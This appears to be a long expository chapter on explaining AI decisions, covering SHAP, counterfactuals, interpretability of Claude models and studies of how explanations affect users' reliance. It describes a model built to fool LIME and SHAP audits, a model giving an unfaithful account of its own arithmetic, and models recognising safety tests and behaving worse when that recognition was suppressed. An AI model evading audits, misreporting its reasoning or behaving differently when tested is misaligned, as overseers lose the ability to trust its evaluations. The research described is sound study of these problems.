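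We already do this with people when enough is at stake. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them matching applications under different names and compare the replies, rather than relying on the employers' own reasons for rejecting applicants. This works like the hint experiment, but it is slow and expensive because each employer can receive only a few applications before getting suspicious. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with one detail changed, and it will have no memory of the earlier attempts.

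## Explanations that researchers extract from a model

Researchers can change one detail of a question and compare the answers instead of relying on the model's own account of its reasons. Most methods for explaining a trained model from the outside build on this idea. They produce *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure computes after training. Some need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model that a researcher can run many times. Others examine the numbers inside the network.

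### Shapley values and a refused loan

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together but contributed unequally. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his solution to machine learning in a method called SHAP. SHAP treats the features of an input as the players and the model's output as the reward.

Take a bank whose model uses only income and postcode. With no information about an applicant, the model's approval score is 0.5 on average. With her income alone it is 0.6, with her postcode alone 0.3, and with both 0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. (To leave out a feature, the software fills in values from other applicants and averages the results.) How much her income contributes depends on whether we add it before or after her postcode:

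| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.3 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For $n$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

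Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any set of features without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, each fraction is one half, which gives the averages in the table. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

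The two values add up to −0.3, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Her income has a Shapley value of zero because it changed the score by 0.1 in one direction when the model had her postcode and by 0.1 in the other when it didn't, and the two changes cancelled out. It would therefore be a mistake to tell her that her income made no difference. The Shapley values also don't show what would have happened if she had earned more, because they compare her income with other applicants' incomes, not with a slightly higher income for her.

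### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how the −0.3 divides up. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people this. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "if your income had been £40,000, the bank would have approved the loan". It could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

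To find such a change, a program searches for an altered input $x'$ that is close to the real input $x$ but gives the desired output $y$. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y)^2 + \sum_j \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{m_j}$$

where $f$ is the model and $m_j$ is a measure of how much feature $j$ typically varies between people. The program increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y$.

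Suppose a second bank calculates its score as 0.02 for every £1,000 of income, plus 0.1 for every year in the current job, minus 0.4, and approves loans at 0.5. An applicant with £30,000 and one year in her job scores 0.3. She would reach 0.5 with £10,000 more income or two more years in the job. If income typically varies by £8,000 and time in a job by four years, the distances are $10/8 = 1.25$ and $2/4 = 0.5$, so the program recommends waiting two years. With other values for typical variation, it might have recommended the higher income. Either change would get her approved, so a bank that shows her only one is choosing between them for her.

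Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual explanation of this kind by running the altered application. The explanation is less reliable as advice, because it changes one feature and holds the others fixed, while in life they may change together. If the applicant gets a new job at £40,000, her time in the job drops to zero and her score is 0.4, so the bank refuses her again. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

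The smallest change that would alter a model's output can also be meaningless to a person. Changes to an image's pixels that are too faint for anyone to see often alter a network's output. The statement "If these 300 pixels had been very slightly darker, the software would not have flagged the scan" may be true, but it doesn't help a radiologist judge whether the flag was right.

### Why a score of zero doesn't mean no effect

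The misleading zero in the loan example is not an accident of the numbers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods can fail in this way. Their theorems cover any method with two properties:

- It is *complete*, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.
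- It is *linear*, meaning that if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these two properties. Integrated Gradients is a popular method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and its output is 0.4 both for an applicant with £30,000 and on average for the comparison group. Every complete method must then give her income an attribution score of $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. But the model's output near £30,000 could be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat, because adjusting the output for people who earn far more or far less can keep the average at 0.4 in each case. So nobody can infer from the 0 how a small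 rise in her income would change the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same holds for any attribution score, any behaviour near the input and any number of features, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are.

They state the result in terms of a test. Somebody looks at the score and decides whether raising the feature would raise the output. If we measure the test's sensitivity and specificity on the models that are hardest for it, then

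$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

which a person could achieve by ignoring the score and tossing a coin.

This is a worst case, and SHAP might do better on the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, some of tables and some of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and moved one feature of an example up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the change about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that measure the model's sensitivity at the input could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

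Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. Those rules may have had no effect, but the values alone don't establish that.

They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to test it. A bank that wants to know whether £1,000 more would help an applicant can change that number and rerun the model. This works well for narrow questions, but it is hopeless for finding out what matters in general, because 20 features with ten possible values each have $10^{20}$ combinations.

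*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent even some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, so the trouble isn't limited to complicated models of the kind Bilodeau's theorem might bring to mind. The paper also contains a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. In the first bank's case, such a method could give income and postcode a joint score of −0.3. That would be correct and would avoid the misleading zero, but the applicant would no longer learn anything about her income in particular.

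### Methods that disagree and models built to fool them

Three sensible procedures give different scores for the first applicant's income. Starting with no information and adding her income gives +0.1. Removing her income from the complete application shows that it had contributed −0.1. The Shapley value is 0. All three scores are calculated correctly, because each procedure measures something slightly different, but a bank that wanted to avoid discussing her income could choose the 0.

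In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree, for instance about which features matter most. The data scientists they studied tended to resolve these conflicts by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew. Adding a third method may not show which of two conflicting explanations is wrong, because each method may measure something different.

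A dishonest developer can also build a model that fools explanation methods, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP also runs the model on artificial inputs. These inputs often look different from real ones. For example, one might combine a teenager's age with thirty years of employment. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decides by race or sex alone when an input looks real, but uses a harmless feature when it looks artificial. On data about criminal defendants and borrowers, the explanations often pointed to the harmless feature.

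Volkswagen's emissions software worked on the same principle, and the defence is similar. An auditor can take real applications from the bank's files and change only the applicant's sex, which makes the test inputs much harder to recognise as artificial. She can also demand the model's code, but this won't help if the whole model is a trained network that behaves this way without a separate detector.

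### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop using explanations of this sort for important decisions. An interpretable model is one people can read and follow directly, such as a points system or a short list of rules.

Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if the explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. She also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features such as age and income, many models tend to predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Her main example is a rule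 list that predicts rearrest about as well as the COMPAS program. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

The argument about imperfect explanations overgeneralises, because an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. "With two more years in your job, you would have got the loan" can be exactly right about one decision without describing how the model treats other applicants. However, the argument does apply to the many explanations that are meant to summarise a model's general behaviour.

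Rudin's argument about accuracy is convincing for loans and rearrest predictions, where an institution has a few dozen features with obvious meanings, so it seems fair to ask the institution to try a simple model first and show that an opaque one does better. The argument is much weaker for mammograms or ordinary language, because no short list of rules about pixels is known to find tumours well. Her group has built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples, so a user can see that one bird's head resembles another. But the network still calculates the resemblance in layers that nobody can read, and it may rate two heads as similar for a reason that no human would guess.

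### Features and circuits inside a language model

People who want to use a large language model can't follow Rudin's advice, because nobody knows how to write an interpretable program that does the same job. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead try to understand the network's computation, and they test their understanding by changing parts of that computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

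1. *Find features.* A single number inside the network usually plays a part in many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the original using 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. One may respond to Texas, for example, and another to words that rhyme with "it".
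2. *Trace their influence.* For one particular prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. They drop the weak links and group related features. The resulting diagram is an *attribution graph*.
3. *Alter the features.* The diagram describes the imitation, so they go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

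The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in more detail and tries it on a smaller model with 18 layers.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the connection or worked it out by way of Texas. The graph suggested that it did both, since the Dallas features fed into Texas features and also linked directly to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This change should have made no difference if the Texas features had played no part in the computation.

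This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that their way of altering features guarantees that some effects inside the model will match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that those will match.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. In the graph, the computation ran along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at a number near 92. Another path used a memorised table for the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

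When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the computation again for this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned to add in whatever way gave correct sums during training, but learned to describe adding by imitating explanations that people have written.

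The model's account is a sound argument for the answer 95 but a poor basis for predicting when the model will fail. A person who adds by carrying can add numbers of any length if she is careful. Someone who believed the model's account would expect the same of the model, but combining a table of last digits with a rough estimate does not guarantee that.

The model also used the last-digit feature in text that didn't ask for a sum. One text contained a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is $1959 + 36 = 1995$, and the model used its feature for adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. An explanation that correctly predicts such an odd error probably describes something the model actually does.

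### What an internal explanation can justify

Sometimes this kind of evidence bears directly on whether to believe an answer. Haiku has features, active by default, that lead it to decline to answer a question. Other features suppress them when a name is familiar. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that his familiar name had partly suppressed the default features, although the model lacked the information to answer. When they weakened the features for familiar names, the model eventually declined to answer. A user who learned this would have a defeater for the answer, because the model answered on the basis of how familiar the name was, not what information it had about his papers.

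Evidence from inside a model can also support an answer, though usually less strongly. In one medical example, a model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about for a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs. It chose visual disturbances. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although nobody had mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. So it apparently chose the original question for a medically sensible reason. In a less clear case, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain, but the graph didn't show whether it was considering possible diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues warn that these results don't mean people can trust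 a model's medical answers without an expert.

The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose which successes to publish, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing. The imitation never matches the original model exactly, so the graphs include "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, but copies those selections from the original. In the experiments with unfamiliar names, some interventions did not have the predicted effect, and others worked only at strengths far beyond what occurs naturally.

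This makes a finding much more informative than the absence of one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model relies on something improper, and a search inside it would discover this one time in four. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 0.16$$

A hospital or bank would gain very little reassurance from such a search and would do better to look at the system's track record. But if the search does find something, and altering it changes the output as predicted, the hospital or bank has learned something it could not have learned from an overall error rate.

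According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the attribution graphs. Replication on open models matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights.

### Reading the words a model doesn't write

A newer method from Anthropic is cheaper and gives results that are easier to read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the layer's numbers $h_\ell$ affects the numbers in the last layer, from which the model picks its words:

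$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The researchers averaged the Jacobian $J_\ell$ over a thousand texts and over positions within them, so that it reflects what a pattern of numbers generally leads the model to say and not only its effect in one sentence. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), multiplies a layer's numbers by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into a ranked list of words.

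When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" at the middle layers, even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out a sum such as $(4+17) \times 2 + 7$, first 21, then 42, then 49 reaches the top of the list as the computation moves through the layers.

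Across 50 questions that need an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of attempts with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5. In a harder experiment, researchers made the same swap in different kinds of questions, for example exchanging France for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts (40%), and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Failures were most common when the original concept had barely appeared on the lens.

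The patterns that the lens picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers, but they seem to matter more than that share suggests. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found the middle step without using the lens and split what they found into the part that the lens can read and the much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part later on.

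Some computations bypass these patterns. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, yet the word affected only one. Someone who reads the list without doing the swap can therefore mistake a word that is merely present for a reason. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will use these patterns. If a model judged scans by well-practised recognition, the lens might show very little of how it did so.

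The tool is also limited to single words or word-pieces, doesn't show how they relate to each other, and produces some lists that make no sense to anyone. Still, it can raise doubts that the model's text wouldn't. In some safety tests, its lists included words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. In some cases, suppressing the patterns behind these words made the model behave worse. An evaluator who saw this would know not to read too much into good behaviour on that test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* independently reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

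### Oh and Jin on faithful explanations of reliable models

Scientists often want to use an explanation of a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a network predicts a disease, and an explanation shows which features the network relies on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that we can't conclude from this that those features are involved in the disease, however accurate the network's predictions are and however faithful the explanation is. We test the network's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither test compares how the network works with how the disease works.

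Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as the training images, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers changed the output far more than swapping other patches of the same size. The markers helped only because the images of sick and healthy people came from different places. The explanations presented the markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs, so a reader had to know something about X-rays to see that the markers were irrelevant to the disease.

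Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it might miss other misleading cues. Sick patients may lie or stand differently from healthy ones when they have an X-ray. If they did so in every hospital, a network that recognised posture would predict just as well as one that recognised disease, and further testing on ordinary patients could not distinguish the two. Researchers would need X-rays of sick patients in the same posture as healthy ones, so they would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions every patient in the same way. To do either, they must already suspect that posture might be misleading the network.

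Finally, Oh and Jin suppose that a network is right about every possible input. It could still reach its answers by a different process from the one in the system it models. For example, scientists might find a sealed adding machine, train a network on its sums, and discover that the network combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits, as Claude does when it adds. Even if the network never made a mistake, they could not conclude that the machine works that way, since it may well carry digits.

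Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify believing a prediction, and object only to the further claim about causes or mechanisms. But part of their argument seems too strong. They say that evidence can't justify a scientist's true belief if she would have the same evidence were the belief false. By that standard a positive biopsy could never justify a diagnosis, because biopsies are occasionally positive in healthy people. Justification depends instead on whether the evidence is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false.

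A network's good predictions may be slight evidence that it works the way the disease does. Suppose that one candidate network in ten works that way, that all of these predict well, and that half of the others do too. Then about 18% of the networks that predict well work the way the disease does, up from 10% of all the candidates. But the calculation depends on how often networks that work differently also predict well, and that figure has to come from outside the network and its explanation. Oh and Jin think that such networks predict well all the time in machine learning, in which case the evidence is weak.

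Oh and Jin argue that researchers would not avoid the problem by building known causes into the network to constrain it to work in ways that match the world. The explanation would then reveal what the researchers had put there. The network could also still carry out each step in its own way, so an account of those details would again describe only the network.

They do think explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as scientists test the hypotheses by other means. Mathematicians did this when they proved the formula about knots that a network had helped them guess.

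Even when a model is transparent, its rules may not explain the pattern they describe. Anyone can read Rudin's rule list and see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. The list is the model, so it is a perfectly faithful explanation of the prediction. But it doesn't show whether young men commit more crimes or the police are quicker to arrest them.

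## How explanations and response times change users' reliance

After reading an explanation, a user still has to accept or reject the answer, which may be right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate | Underreliance |
| System is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate |

The table classifies decisions by how they turn out, so a single case doesn't show whether the user was reasonable. Researchers therefore look at many answers and compare how often users accept right ones with how often they accept wrong ones.

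If an explanation raises the shares of right and wrong answers that users accept by the same amount, users have become more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether this is harmful depends on how often the system is right. If both shares rise by ten percentage points, users of a system that is right 90% of the time accept nine more right answers and one more wrong answer in every hundred, while users of a system that is right half the time accept five more of each. Many experiments use systems that are wrong unusually often, so they can make extra trust look worse than it would be with a more accurate system.

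### Explanations that raise acceptance of any answer

If a person and an AI system make different mistakes, the person can in principle do better than either would alone by knowing when to overrule the system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help with this, using tasks from three datasets and a system about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the system's help, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. These experiments predate today's language models.

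Medical training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of a model they had deliberately biased, for example in how it treated elderly or obese patients. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly, according to *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on AI and urological images. Explanations did not prevent the drop.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a map of the pixels that most affected it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase is not statistically significant and amounts to one more correct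 reading for every five surgeons. It could also be due to practice, since the map came last.

Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how much confidence people had in a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no better. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in this study are several generations old, but the same adjustment could work with newer ones, provided their internal confidence is well calibrated.

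### Showing users the model's reasoning

A convincing argument is evidence for an answer only if arguments for wrong answers are less convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this difference for several kinds of text. They gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

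The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. They report the figures in the first column below, and those in the second follow from the participants' overall accuracy.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the chain | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 75% | 58% |
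| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Reading a chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about two. Palod and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that chains of thought, like one-sided arguments, make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who read the chain judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read both sides. The two-sided text stands out because people who read it accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. But each figure in the table comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

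If readers behaved the same way with a model that is right 80% of the time, about 85% of the answers they accepted after reading the chain would be right, a small gain over the 82% if they saw only the answer. But readers of the chain would also reject so many right answers that they would judge only about 70% of all answers correctly, while somebody who accepted everything would be right about 80% of the time. So letting people judge answers they can't check may do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

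Sometimes a user can't check the model's argument but has information the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) created such a case in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people who played hiring managers.

1. Each participant studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether new candidates would be hired, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
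2. In the first 20 rounds, both the participant and the model knew the candidate's scores for education and experience.
3. In the next 20 rounds, the participant also learned how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which was the most important of the three scores. The researchers told participants that the model did not have it.
4. One group saw the model's recommendation without its reasoning. The other two saw a short or a long version of its reasoning, which the researchers had edited to resemble what commercial products show.

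In the later rounds, people's final decisions agreed with the model 77.3% of the time without the reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. So people trusted the model more after reading its reasoning, although they knew the model lacked the most useful score. Learning that score improved their accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 or 15.0 points when they did.

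Chen, Gao and Liang take this to mean that the model's reasoning displaces people's own knowledge. The rise in agreement supports this view, but the smaller improvement is harder to interpret because it is measured from the earlier rounds, when the researchers say reasoning had already made people modestly more accurate. A group that starts out more accurate has less to gain, so the final decisions may have suffered less than the difference of two or three points suggests.

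*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether planting errors in a model's chain of thought lowers users' trust. It found that trust depended mainly on whether users agreed with the model's verdict. Those who agreed with the verdict and trusted it more also detected fewer errors. They often missed omitted steps, possibly because people are used to arguments that leave a premise unstated.

### Explanations that make checking easier

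Explanations can help people check an AI's answer as well as persuade them to accept it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money people could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions because they made the suggested route easier to check.

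A simple version of this idea is that a user will check an answer if

$$q \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance she gives to the answer being wrong, $L$ is what a mistake would cost her, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose she thinks one answer in ten is wrong and a mistake would take 30 minutes to put right. Checking is then worth up to three minutes of her time. If a check takes five minutes she won't bother, but if an explanation cuts this to one minute, she will.

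The same explanation can also lower $q$. If its fluency convinces her that only one answer in fifty is wrong, she will spend at most 36 seconds checking, so she will skip even the one-minute check. So an explanation can make checking easier and still lead people to check less. Paying people more for correct decisions raises $L$, which would explain why money mattered in the maze.

Explanations worked comparatively well in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model's explanation, participants agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected fewer than half (47.5%) of its wrong ones, the best results of any type of help in the study. These rates imply that participants with explanations were right about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the model alone. No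 other group beat the model. Explanations probably worked well partly because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each claim in the explanation against the text.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found nearly the opposite. People who saw only a model's prediction relied on it more when it was accurate, so they had some ability to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Explanations written to be persuasive increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and average accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

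An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that users checked anything. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered 45.7% of questions correctly on their own and 57.5% after reading a model's analysis. Some wrote that they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed expert or reliable. People who defer to a source more accurate than they are will score higher even if they understand none of its reasons, but an expert tone doesn't show that a source is more accurate.

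People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which used models from that period, found that explanations helped people assess factual claims except when the model was convincingly wrong. People's average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for their mistaken judgements. People who took longer were hardly more accurate.

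Users seem to benefit from something they can compare with evidence that doesn't come from the model. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. According to the summary by Palod and colleagues, sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. A source lets users look up a claim, and an inconsistency shows them that at least one claim must be false. If a model's only explanation is that a loan applicant's "overall profile indicates elevated risk", the loan officer has no source to look up and no inconsistency to notice, and can judge the explanation only by how professional it sounds.

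### Explaining an unfavourable court ruling

People affected by a decision also react to explanations, and they usually know less about the system than its operators do. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

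| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable ("cognitive trust") | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process ("affective trust") | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These changes are large, but they only moved people from distrust to roughly the middle of the scale, and the average participant still leaned towards appealing. The researchers attribute most of the effect to people feeling they were treated with respect, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

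The reported results don't show whether the extra trust was warranted, because they include no measure of whether the imagined ruling was right. A general explanation of how a system works would presumably be the same for every litigant, so it couldn't help any of them find a mistake in their own case. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93-point reduction from an explanation of the particular recommendation. This suggests that people responded much more to receiving an explanation than to what it revealed about their case.

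Fewer appeals would be good if people gave up only the hopeless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and people appeal half of all the rulings. The higher court then hears about 50 appeals against wrong rulings. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for right and wrong rulings alike, the court hears about 10 fewer appeals against wrong rulings and 90 fewer against right ones. Researchers could test whether explanations mainly discourage hopeless appeals by giving some participants a ruling with a factual error in the reasons and checking whether they remain as willing to appeal as people who received no explanation.

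Respectful treatment doesn't support the belief that a process is reliable, which is what cognitive trust measures. It may still be valuable in itself, and a court may owe people an explanation even if it makes no ruling more accurate. Perceived accuracy also seems to matter to people. In two experiments, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, and that a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrow the gap. Beliefs about the accuracy of the outcome and the thoroughness of the judge seemed to explain the gap better than doubts about whether litigants could voice their views.

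These are all reactions to imagined cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK. Someone who has lost their home or benefits may be harder to reassure.

### Waiting as a sign of thought

Users who don't know how a system works can still notice how long it takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies, with 1,928 people, that compared reactions to fast and slow predictions. In the first two, about 600 participants imagined having to forecast students' success or a product's sales, with advice from a colleague or from an algorithm called StatCast. In the scenarios, the advice came, for example, "immediately" or "after a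 long pause".

Participants rated slow predictions from a colleague as more accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from the algorithm as less accurate. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. In a later study with money at stake, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's sports predictions when it made them quickly. Efendić and colleagues found that people took slowness as a sign of effort whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. They thought forecasting was hard for people, so effort suggested care, but they thought it was easy for an algorithm, so effort didn't make its prediction seem any better.

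Language models do things that don't look easy, and waiting seems to affect judgements of them differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people work with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on writing or advice tasks. The software waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each answer, then displayed the text at the same speed for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful than people who waited longer did, and less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Many of those who waited longer interpreted the delay as deliberation, though long waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about reliability.

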